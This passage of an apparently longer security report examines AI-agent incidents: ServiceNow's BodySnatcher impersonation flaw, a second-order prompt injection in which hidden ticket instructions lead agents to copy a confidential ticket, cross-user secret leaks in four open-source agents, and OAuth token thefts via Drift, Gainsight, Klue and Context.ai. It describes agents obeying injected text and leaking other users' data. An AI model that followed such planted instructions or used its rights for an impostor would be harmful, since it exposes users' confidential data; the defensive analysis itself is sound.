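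ServiceNow's Now Assist agent application also came with an example agent that could create a record in any table of the customer's database, including the tables that store user accounts and their roles. Costello gave the agent instructions in an administrator's name, and it created a new account with the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in with full control of the test system.

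The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record because ServiceNow had put this tool in supervised mode, which requires a person to approve its actions. The approval had to come from the user instructing the agent, but ServiceNow treated Costello as that user. He couldn't see the agent's questions, but he sent approvals anyway and the agent accepted them. Supervised mode therefore can't protect users from somebody posing as them, though it can protect them from an agent's mistakes.

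The agent was following instructions from its apparent user, so this attack did not involve prompt injection. An impersonator can do more through the agent than through the chatbot, because the chatbot offers prepared workflows, while the agent accepts an open-ended instruction and works out the steps itself. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents for sensitive work.

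Stricter login rules would have come too late to help. AppOmni notes that an attacker could have had the agent change those rules or create a new interface to the data that required no login.

### The fix and the evidence on exploitation

AppOmni reported BodySnatcher to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts for customers one week later, according to the company advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update.

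MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026. In it, ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, because an attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything. ServiceNow also classed the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", although the attack began with a weak identity check. This fits Costello's finding that the false identity was of little use until a powerful agent accepted it.

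| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18, according to AppOmni; MITRE starts the range at 5.0.26 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow changed the shared secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that these changes don't fix any connections customers built with the same weak account linking, or any agents they built with as much power. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when ServiceNow links an outside sender to an account, which would have stopped BodySnatcher before the attacker reached any agent. It also advises companies to review agents before deployment and switch off those they no longer use. ServiceNow's management software flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

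ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation as "none" in the public record on 14 January 2026.

However, such an attack would have been easy to miss. Costello told TechInformed that investigators can't tell from conversation logs whether someone faked the user's identity. They would have to notice a request from an unusual network address, or an account an agent had created with an outside email address. ServiceNow could presumably look for these signs on the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own would have to check themselves. The lack of known attacks is therefore reassuring for hosted customers, but less so for the others.

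AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", a claim that is hard to test. The number of exposed companies was probably large, but well short of all 8,400 ServiceNow customers. Costello told TechInformed that every customer was at risk because ServiceNow gave all of them the example agent, but he wrote in his own report that the agent came with the Now Assist application, and that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the affected software.

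### Agents that recruit other agents

The weakness AppOmni disclosed in November 2025 required no false identity. It started with an ordinary user and an agent that seemed harmless.

When a ServiceNow agent can't complete a request, a program called the orchestrator looks for another agent that can, and the software passes the work over. This feature, which the company calls agent discovery, can make up for an agent's missing tools. For example, an agent that can only read and summarise tickets can't change records or send mail, but another agent may do so in its place. The user sees the result but usually not the handoff.

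AppOmni describes a test with two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. Only an administrator could use them. Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's.

1. The user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description, addressed to any agent that read it.
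2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket.
3. The agent followed the instructions, which called for the contents of a confidential ticket, and recruited the record-keeping agent to fetch them.
4. The record-keeping agent opened the confidential ticket with the administrator's rights and copied its text into the user's ticket.
5. The user opened the ticket and read the confidential text.

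ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. AppOmni calls the method second-order prompt injection, because the attacker's text stays in a record until an agent working for somebody else reads it.

ServiceNow's access rules also worked as designed. They kept the user from reading the confidential ticket but let the administrator's agent read it, which made the agent a confused deputy. Nothing left the company's system, so a filter on outgoing email would not have caught the leak. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send the contents of records to an outside address.

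Any agent that reads text written by someone other than its user is open to this attack, and nearly every help desk ticket is written by someone else.

### The defaults and ServiceNow's reply

Several default settings contributed to the attack. AppOmni identified the first three in the table, and ServiceNow's documentation describes the other two.

| Setting | Default | Effect in the ticket attack |
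|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both available models support agent discovery | The sorting agent can look for help |
| Team | Agents deployed to the same assistant join one team | It can reach the record-keeping agent |
| Discoverability | On when someone publishes an agent | The orchestrator can choose the record-keeping agent |
| Identity | An agent runs as the user who starts it | Both agents work with the administrator's rights |
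| Role masking, which limits the roles an agent may use | Off unless an administrator enables it | The agents have all the administrator's roles |

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) advises customers to keep the default identity unless they have a specific need to change it. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) warns that leaving role masking off may increase the risk of accidental data exposure. Masking could have stopped an agent from granting the administrator role, but it might not have stopped the copying, because an agent that handles tickets needs permission to read them.

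AppOmni says the attack succeeds only if the agents' tools can act without approval, which isn't one of the defaults it lists. ServiceNow says a setting that makes supervised tools run on their own is off by default, so either ServiceNow or the customer must have let the record-keeping agent's tools act freely. Supervision would help more here than against BodySnatcher, because the request for approval would go to the real administrator, who could see that sorting a ticket doesn't involve copying another one. It would help less if the administrator had to approve hundreds of actions a day and stopped reading them.

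ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Costello agreed that the behaviour wasn't a bug, and disagreed with ServiceNow mainly about how risky the software's defaults were.

There is a good case for each default on its own. An agent that runs with its user's permissions can't give her access she doesn't already have, so security specialists usually prefer this arrangement. Discovery saves companies from building a workflow for every combination of agents. Administrators can change any of these settings.

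The combination causes the trouble, and many administrators may not know they have it. AppOmni writes that agents often end up in one team without users noticing. A documentation update helps only customers who read it and then change their settings, while the BodySnatcher fix reached most hosted customers in a day without any effort from them. ServiceNow replied that it intended the software to behave this way, but that doesn't show the defaults were sensible for a help desk, where agents constantly read other people's text.

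AppOmni recommends always using supervised mode for powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email. It also advises companies to put agents into separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. An attacker could still mislead the first agent, but that agent would have fewer ways to do harm. A stricter design would limit an agent to rights held by both its user and the author of the text it is reading. The agent then couldn't have opened the confidential ticket, because the attacker wasn't allowed to read it. But it also couldn't compare a new ticket with other employees' earlier ones, which is an ordinary part of help-desk work.

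AppOmni stands to gain from the warning because it announced a product that blocks prompt injection against ServiceNow's agents in a press release of 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the basic finding does not depend on AppOmni alone.

### What users can get through a shared agent

In the ticket attack, the user had to wait for a colleague with more rights to start an agent. With a shared agent that has its own elevated rights, the user doesn't have to wait. ServiceNow lets administrators run an agent as an "AI user", a fixed account with its own roles, so that a task can succeed even if the person who starts it lacks the rights it requires. That person can then use the agent's rights as well as their own.

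Companies have sound reasons to give an agent rights that its users lack. An employee who is locked out of her account can't unlock it herself, but an agent with the right to unlock accounts can do it for her. Operating systems have long had programs that raise a user's rights for one specific job. An agent is riskier than such a program when it holds broad rights and accepts open-ended requests, because the user can then ask for something the agent's owner never had in mind.

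Administrators can restrict who may start a ServiceNow agent, but the company's documentation warns that this doesn't limit what the agent can access once it is running. Role masking doesn't apply to AI users either.

Elevated rights can also pass from one agent to the next, because ServiceNow checks the roles of each agent's immediate caller. For example, a company might let any manager start a workflow for new employees that runs as an AI user with access to personnel files. The workflow then calls an agent that only the personnel department may start. Because the workflow has the required role, ServiceNow runs the agent, although the manager could not have started it directly. Such a chain can now also begin in another company's software, since ServiceNow's agents can take on work for AI systems built on Google Cloud or Azure OpenAI (ServiceNow, 2026).

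Dehghantanha counts it as privilege escalation when people use an agent's rights to do what they could not do directly, and treats this as a step that often comes before data theft. A tool that only searches company documents can have the same effect. If it doesn't check the user's rights, its answers may draw on files the user could not open.

A shared agent also makes each employee's account more valuable to an attacker. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* points out that someone who takes over an account can get whatever the agent will fetch for that employee, even if the employee has few permissions. The paper recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which limit the agent to the user's own permissions, but warns that narrow tokens can complicate legitimate work.

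The paper's small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1 suggests that limiting access works better than filtering text. When the agent's environment contained credentials, they leaked in all ten runs, and removing them stopped the leaks. Injected instructions in files caused unsafe behaviour in nine of ten runs, and a content filter only reduced this to five runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and none of the tests involved two users with different rights.

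### Two users, one agent

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, did test what happens when one user asks an agent for another's information. They chose four popular open-source agents:

- OpenClaw is a general assistant that can use a person's files, command line and online accounts.
- IronClaw is a version of the same idea rebuilt with security as its main aim.
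- Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, with a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines.
- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers installed each agent on its own virtual machine and reset it to the same clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded the agent's actions, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agent's own account. They mostly kept the recommended default settings and used Qwen3.5-122b, an open-weight language model. The two users talked to the agent through a messaging service.

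The study covered sixteen attacks, of which four directly affected another person. In the simplest, one user told the agent a secret and another asked for it. In a second, the attacker asked the agent to replace the secret wherever it was stored, and the first user later received the false version. In an office, the altered information might be a supplier's bank details. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

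| What the attacker tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Change another user's information | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Find out who else used the agent | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Send an unsolicited message to another person | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

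All four agents leaked the secret because none of them properly separated one user's session from another's. Restricting the agent as a whole did not solve this. NemoClaw's container, for example, stopped an attacker from stealing credentials from the computer, but it did not protect one user from another because both users' conversations were inside it.

When the researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three more models, some resisted more than others. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed the secret, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused until the researchers added a simple prompt injection. GPT-5.5 read the secret but returned only a redacted version, though it disclosed the secret on OpenClaw. A company therefore can't rely on a model's refusal in one product to protect the same data in another. A newer model might refuse more often, but as long as the agent can open the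 other user's files, the protection depends on the model refusing each time.

On OpenClaw, changing another user's information worked with Qwen but failed with the other three models. To save money, Pirch and colleagues did not tailor their prompts to those three, so a determined attacker might have done better. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts, so the results show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

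These agents are a poor stand-in for ServiceNow, whose database has separate access rules for each user. They are closer to a personal assistant shared by a small team, which could avoid the cross-user leaks by giving each person a separate installation. The researchers used invented secrets and test accounts, so they exposed nobody's data, and they reported the weaknesses to the developers.

For shared agents, Pirch and colleagues propose giving each user their own session storage and workspace, enforced by software outside the language model. Operating system designers developed similar separation for time-shared computers like those at Tymshare. The proposal would close the direct route from one user's conversation to another's, but it would not have stopped the ticket attack on ServiceNow, because the administrator's agent was allowed to open both tickets.

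## Salesloft Drift: one chat agent's stolen tokens and hundreds of customers

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent for company websites, to copy data out of Salesforce. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' systems, so the thieves didn't need to trick the agent or even talk to it. Unlike AppOmni's demonstrations against ServiceNow, this was a real breach, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*.

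### What Drift did and why it held tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors and pass likely buyers to the sales staff. The Record reported that Salesloft, which makes sales software, had acquired Drift the year before the breach. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, used the chatbot to let visitors to its own site get in touch (Cloudflare, 2025).

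Salespeople get more out of a chat when they can see it alongside everything else the company knows about the customer, which is usually in Salesforce. Drift's *Integration Settings, Mappings, and Errors, Oh My* describes a two-way connection. Drift sends Salesforce new leads (possible buyers), contacts, chat records and booked meetings. On some plans, Drift also receives lists of accounts (the companies a sales team deals with). An answer to *How can Drift be integrated into Salesforce?* on the software review site G2 adds that Drift can read opportunities (possible deals) but not change them.

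Drift had to record leads from visitors at all hours and couldn't wait for an employee to log in each time, so each customer approved the connection once and Drift kept the tokens. It stored all its customers' tokens in its own cloud environment, so an intruder there could get into hundreds of companies' systems without attacking any of those companies. Strong passwords and second login factors didn't protect customers against the use of a stolen token.

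### From a GitHub account to the tokens

The thieves reached that environment through Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, reconstructed the route, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* published the findings:

1. Between March and June 2025, the intruder used the GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs.
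2. During the same months, the intruder explored the Drift and Salesloft applications. Mandiant found only limited exploration on the Salesloft side.
3. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service, and obtained the tokens for customers' integrations.
4. With those tokens, the intruder read the customers' data.

Mandiant's final summary dates the first suspicious activity to 22 March, more than four months before the thefts from customers began. It also says the intruder used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some from the settings of running programs. Those secrets may have given the intruder access to the AWS environment, although the summary doesn't say so. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account, and the final summary doesn't either.

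### Ten days of queries

The thieves stole data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, using a Python program to automate the work for each victim. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the thieves' queries. The thieves first counted a company's accounts, opportunities, users and support cases, then retrieved details of its users and, in a single query, up to 10,000 cases.

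Cloudflare's logs give the fullest record of what this looked like at one company. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The thief logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential and lists the kinds of record in it |
| 13 August, 19:33 | The thief looks up how support cases are structured and retrieves a first batch |
| 14 August | Over several hours, the thief counts accounts, contacts and users, studies how the support team handles cases, and checks how many requests Salesforce allows |
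| 16 August, 19:28 | The thief counts the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | From a new network address, the thief exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Deleting the job removed the most obvious trace, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two more US victims, whose intruder used the same address as Cloudflare's intruder on 17 and 18 August. At one of them, the login, queries, export and deletion all took place within a minute.

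### Passwords and keys in support cases

Support cases can contain secrets because customers often send whatever might help support staff find the fault. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers for passwords or keys, but some pasted them into their messages, along with logs that can also contain secrets. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to act in a customer's Cloudflare account. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Customers of the security company Palo Alto Networks had also left credentials in support notes that the thieves reached, according to NHI Mgmt Group.

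The thieves could therefore use one company's Salesforce records to get into the systems of its customers, including customers that had never used Drift. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves mainly wanted to harvest credentials. The thieves looked in particular for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data. Long-term AWS keys are easy to find in a large body of text because their identifiers contain the letters AKIA. One sample query that Clari/Salesloft published retrieved the subject, description and comments of 2,000 cases at a time, while another searched a field for known patterns of secrets before exporting anything.

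The thieves also tried to use at least one credential they had found, an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer. They tested it on 9 August, three days before they first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it, but thinks it may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the thieves were testing one victim's secrets against another company's service within about a day of starting.

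There is less evidence that such attempts succeeded. In late August Mandiant told CyberScoop that it had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its investigations at the time. But that was early, and later misuse would be hard to trace to Drift, because a company that finds an intruder in its AWS account may not remember that an engineer once pasted the key into a supplier's help form.

### The revocation and the email tokens

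On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, and the thefts stopped. Because all these customers relied on the same integration, one breach had exposed them all, but the two companies could also protect them together. Revoking the tokens didn't help customers who had connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves, since they had to cancel those keys one by one.

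Salesloft wrongly said at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. About a week later, on 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects to employees' mailboxes. They had used these on 9 August to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its office software. They could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift. Google revoked those tokens too and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

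Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, initially without some of its integrations.

Estimates of the damage differ because they count different things. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers", and The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. The true number of affected organisations is probably well above 22, since many companies never announce a breach. It may be below 700 if the thieves didn't attack every organisation whose tokens they held.

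### What Drift needed and what its tokens allowed

Neither Salesloft's notices nor Google's report lists the scopes of the stolen tokens, but we can compare Drift's description of its work with what the thieves did.

| Salesforce records | Use by Drift, according to its own descriptions | Use by the thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Leads and contacts | Adds and updates them | Counted contacts at Cloudflare |
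| Accounts and opportunities | Reads them | Counted them and retrieved information |
| Users, meaning the customer's own employees | None mentioned | Retrieved names, email addresses, phone numbers and last logins |
| Support cases | None mentioned | Exported the text in bulk |

Drift might need some employee records to pass a visitor to the right salesperson. A company might also want it to open a new support case when a visitor reports a problem, but this wouldn't require reading everyone else's. A sales chatbot almost certainly didn't need access to old cases, where customers had left their keys.

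Harika (2025), in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack*, goes further, saying Drift's access was "far beyond chatbot needs". Harika, the security chief of the payments company REPAY, doesn't list the permissions. The excess probably varied between customers. Drift worked in Salesforce through an "integration user", an account that each customer set up. Drift warned that wrong permissions on this account were among the most common problems it saw, which gave administrators a reason to grant too many permissions. Cloudflare now advises companies never to give a vendor an administrator's account, but it doesn't say what rights its own Drift account had.

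Some companies, including the security company Sophos, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Sophos (2025) reported that this had greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data, though its sales staff presumably had to get their leads from Drift in some other way. A compromise would have been to let Drift read accounts and contacts but not support cases. Thieves would still have got names and email addresses, but not the pasted keys.

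### How visible the theft was

The thieves' logins looked legitimate because Salesforce received a valid token from an approved application, but other signs exposed the thieves. Harika's claim that the tokens made their queries "indistinguishable from legitimate chatbot activity" is therefore true only of the login. Microsoft (2026) says much the same as Harika about this and similar campaigns.

Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of network addresses. The thieves connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. One of their programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". They also exported a company's whole support history and then deleted the export job, which a chatbot that records leads doesn't normally do.

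Darktrace says its software, which looks for unusual behaviour, flagged the theft at one of the two customers Foulger describes and suggested disabling the account. The customer's settings required a person to approve that step first. Darktrace has a product to promote, but its version of events fits the evidence from Cloudflare and Salesloft. The problem was mostly that, as Harika says, companies typically monitor what their employees do in Salesforce but not what connected applications do there.

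A company could also have set Salesforce to accept Drift's credentials only from Drift's IP addresses. That would have blocked the thieves without anyone having to notice them, unless they had found a way to send their queries from Drift's servers.

### Gainsight and Klue

Two later breaches, involving Gainsight and Klue, followed a similar course. Gainsight makes software that companies use to keep customers, and Klue makes an AI platform that gives sales staff information about competitors. Both held tokens for their customers' Salesforce systems.

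On 19 November 2025 Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's addresses. It revoked all the tokens the same day. The next day somebody emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes that customers had issued them between October 2017 and August 2023. The thieves had tested about 250 on 22 October to see which still worked, and used the working ones from 16 to 19 November. Krempges (2025) writes in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* that Salesforce first named three affected customers and then sent a longer list.

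Nobody has established where the tokens came from. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reported early on that ShinyHunters, a group of data thieves, had got in with secrets stolen through Drift. The age of the tokens makes this less likely. Only about 23% of them were still in Gainsight's systems in November 2025, so the file looks like a copy made in 2023, two years before the Drift thefts. An old copy could still have been among the Drift data, but there is no evidence that it was. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* reports no sign of an active intruder in the company's logs, but those logs go back only one year, so they can't show whether somebody broke in earlier.

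The Klue breach was more like Drift's. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* says that on 11 June 2026 an intruder with a stolen GitHub access token added code to the service that runs Klue's integrations. The code collected customers' tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut the intruder out that morning. Investigators from the security firm CrowdStrike could not find out how the intruder got the GitHub token. BetaKit reports that the intruder used an old credential, reportedly from a small pilot project in 2022.

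Salesforce was only one of the services involved. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, lists nine platforms whose tokens the intruder stole, including Slack, Zoom, Google Drive and SharePoint. A group calling itself Icarus then demanded money. Staff at Huntress, a security company, received emails on 16 June that gave them 48 hours to reply, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*.

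| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the thieves got the tokens | Through the vendor's GitHub account and then its cloud environment | Unknown | Through code added with a stolen GitHub access token |
| Known use against Salesforce | 8 to 18 August 2025 | 16 to 19 November 2025 | 11 to 12 June 2026 |
| First alarm | 19 August, from Salesloft | 19 November, from Salesforce | 12 June, from Salesforce |

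Detection came sooner each time, after eleven days, three days and one day. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the Gainsight thieves had already spent a day in October testing their tokens. Faster detection also has limited value when a thief can copy a company's support cases in three minutes.

The vendors still kept tokens for many customers in one place, and a credential for a developer's tool could still lead an intruder to them. Gainsight now replaces its tokens every few hours and restricts them to trusted addresses, which would have stopped thieves with a file of tokens from 2023. These measures would probably have been less effective against the intruder at Klue, who could collect fresh tokens as long as the added code was running. Klue also says Salesforce traced the suspicious activity to Klue's own integration service. If the intruder's queries came from there,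 an address check would have let them through.

### Whether these breaches are AI risks

The Drift breach did not depend on AI. Thieves stole credentials from a supplier and used them to copy data. They did not deceive a model, so a better-behaved model or a filter against prompt injection would have made no difference. A plain contact form that copied leads into Salesforce would have needed much the same tokens, and the thieves could have used them in the same way.

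The Drift breach also had clear precedents. In 2022 an attacker stole OAuth tokens that two programming services, Heroku and Travis CI, held for their users. According to NHI Mgmt Group, the attacker copied private code from dozens of organisations and then used an AWS key found in it, much as the Drift thieves hoped to do with keys from support cases. AppOmni's security chief, Cory Michal, told CyberScoop that connections between cloud services had long been a blind spot for most large companies. In the months before the Drift breach, thieves were also getting into Salesforce by telephone. Microsoft describes callers who posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a fake version of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records. The employees gave broad access to an application that was not presented as an AI agent.

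Those who do count Drift as an AI risk worry mainly about future breaches. Harika expects agents to make such breaches much worse, because they will work across many services with the same trust companies gave Drift and as little monitoring. An opinion piece in CyberScoop also identifies chatbots and their excessive scopes as the larger underlying problem.

This argument is somewhat persuasive, because an agent becomes more useful with every system it can reach, which gives its owner a reason to keep adding connections. An agent's access needs are also hard to predict. Both encourage owners to grant broad access and leave it in place, and a vendor that serves many customers will accumulate thousands of these grants.

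But the three breaches don't show that this is already happening. Drift's access to support cases was too broad, but nothing suggests it was broader because a language model was involved. Klue's product uses AI and connected to at least nine services, but software that gathers information for sales teams would benefit from many of those connections even without AI. Testing the prediction would require comparing the permissions companies give to agents with those they give to conventional software for the same jobs.

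The sceptics are right about the cause of the Drift breach. Calling it an AI failure would suggest remedies, such as safer models, that could not have prevented it. The breach is still relevant to a company deciding whether to connect an agent, because the company must trust the vendor to protect the agent's token as well as trust the agent to work as intended.

Agents may mainly affect how easily a company can spot a theft. The Drift thieves stood out partly because the chatbot had a narrow job. Exporting thousands of support cases had nothing to do with recording leads, so anyone who looked at the logs would have had reason to be suspicious. A general office assistant, however, might read thousands of support cases because a manager asked which complaints were most common. A thief with that assistant's token could make the same queries, and the company would find it much harder to tell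 them from legitimate ones.

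## Vercel and Context.ai: one employee's broad permission grant

An employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, used a work account to sign up for Context.ai, a small vendor of AI agents. Vercel itself had not chosen to use Context.ai, whereas Drift's customers had each chosen to connect the chat agent to Salesforce. In spring 2026 a thief used the OAuth token from the sign-up to get into the employee's Google account and from there into Vercel's systems, where the thief read settings stored for customers, including passwords and keys. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April 2026. Wiz, in *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, calls it a double supply chain attack because the thief went through one supplier to reach Vercel and then through Vercel to reach its customers.

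### From the AI tool to the customers' secrets

Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite in June 2025 for individual users rather than companies. The suite's agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications, which required OAuth tokens. Context.ai described the theft of those tokens in its *Security Update* (2026), and Vercel (2026) described the later steps in a security bulletin:

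1. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's environment on AWS and probably copied the tokens of some AI Office Suite users.
2. The intruder used one of these tokens to get into a Vercel employee's account on Google Workspace, and took the account over.
3. Through the Google account, the intruder got into the employee's account on Vercel.
4. From there, the intruder moved into one of Vercel's internal environments and on through other systems.
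5. The intruder listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those that nobody had marked as sensitive.

A token doesn't reveal the account's password, and neither company has explained how the intruder used it to gain control of the whole Google account. It is also unclear what the intruder did next. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), they may have used the Google identity to log in to other services, found passwords in the employee's mail or files, or gone through another connected tool. A token with broad scopes would have made it easier to search for passwords.

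### Environment variables and the sensitive setting

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on, rather than from its own code. An online shop might have one called DATABASE_URL, which contains the address and password of its customer database. Developers use environment variables to keep passwords out of code that many people may be able to read, and to give the test and live versions of a program different values. A hosting company stores the values and supplies them whenever it builds or runs the program.

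At the time of the breach, Vercel's customers could store a variable as ordinary or sensitive. Members of the customer's team could read an ordinary variable on Vercel's website at any time. Nobody could read a sensitive variable's value there after it was saved, though the customer's program could still use it. New variables were ordinary unless the developer changed the setting. "Non-sensitive" therefore referred only to the setting, so even the key to a payment service counted as non-sensitive if the developer hadn't marked it as sensitive.

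Vercel encrypted both ordinary and sensitive variables, as it had explained in *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, which introduced the setting. Trend Micro's analysis lists ordinary variables as unencrypted in one table, but elsewhere quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying that Vercel encrypted all of them. Encryption protects stored data from someone who copies the disks, but it gave little protection here because Vercel's systems had to decrypt ordinary variables to show them to customers, and the thief was working inside those systems. Vercel had no evidence that the thief had read any sensitive values, according to The Hacker News (2026).

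Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. Some of these hold harmless settings, such as a public web address. But a customer whose variables the thief had read needed to check them all, replace each password or key at the service that issued it, and then redeploy the program, because older deployments keep using the old value. Deleting the Vercel project wouldn't have helped, since a stolen database password works until somebody changes it at the database.

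Attackers can reach such a store of secrets without an AI tool. In October 2026 an attacker combined several exploits to break into Railway, another hosting company, and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of its customers' workspaces, or about 100,000 (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

### Malware, a leaked key and a two-million-dollar offer

Accounts of the breach often begin in February 2026, a month before the intrusion that Context.ai confirmed. The earlier date comes from *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* by Hudson Rock, a company that sells information about computers infected with password-stealing malware. The company's records included a Context.ai employee's computer, from which a program called Lumma Stealer had taken logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. The employee had been downloading cheats for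 the game Roblox, a common source of such malware. Hudson Rock had no other infection on record at Context.ai and judged it "highly probable" that the intruder had got in this way.

That is a reasonable guess, but an intruder could have used a method that leaves no trace in Hudson Rock's records. Context.ai doesn't mention malware in its statement, and Wiz calls the link unconfirmed. Trend Micro labels the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's statement, but the statement covers only the AWS intrusion and the tokens. Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, then corrected this on 21 April to about February 2026, which reduced its estimate of the attack's length from 22 months to about two. If the malware turns out to be unrelated, the earliest firm date is March.

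Hudson Rock also says that it had the stolen logins more than a month before its report, and that cancelling them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. The claim about prevention is true only if the intruder used those logins, and Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in making it because it sells alerts about stolen logins.

On 19 April somebody using the name ShinyHunters, the group that early reports had linked to the Gainsight breach, advertised Vercel data on a criminal forum. SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* reports an asking price of $2 million for data that included databases, access keys, employee accounts and source code. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It's Not Involved* describes the $2 million as a demand to Vercel, so it is unclear whether this was a sale price or a ransom.

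ShinyHunters denied any part in the breach. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reported that Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, thought the seller was probably an imposter using the group's well-known name, but said "the exposure risk is real". Vercel has confirmed the theft of variables but not of the other items the seller advertised. It worked with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies to check the software packages it publishes, which many developers build into their own programs, and found no tampering.

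Some evidence suggests that a stolen key was already circulating before Vercel's announcement. Trend Micro reports that a customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, received a warning from OpenAI on 10 April about a leaked API key that he said had never existed outside Vercel. OpenAI usually sends such warnings when it finds a key in a public place. If Zagoruiko was right, at least one secret was exposed nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. Vercel also later found customer accounts that showed signs of compromise apparently unrelated to this breach, so the key could have leaked another way.

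Rauch wrote that he strongly suspected AI had sped up the attackers, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Vercel has not published evidence for this, and the Drift thefts showed that ordinary scripts are also fast.

### Who was responsible for the grant

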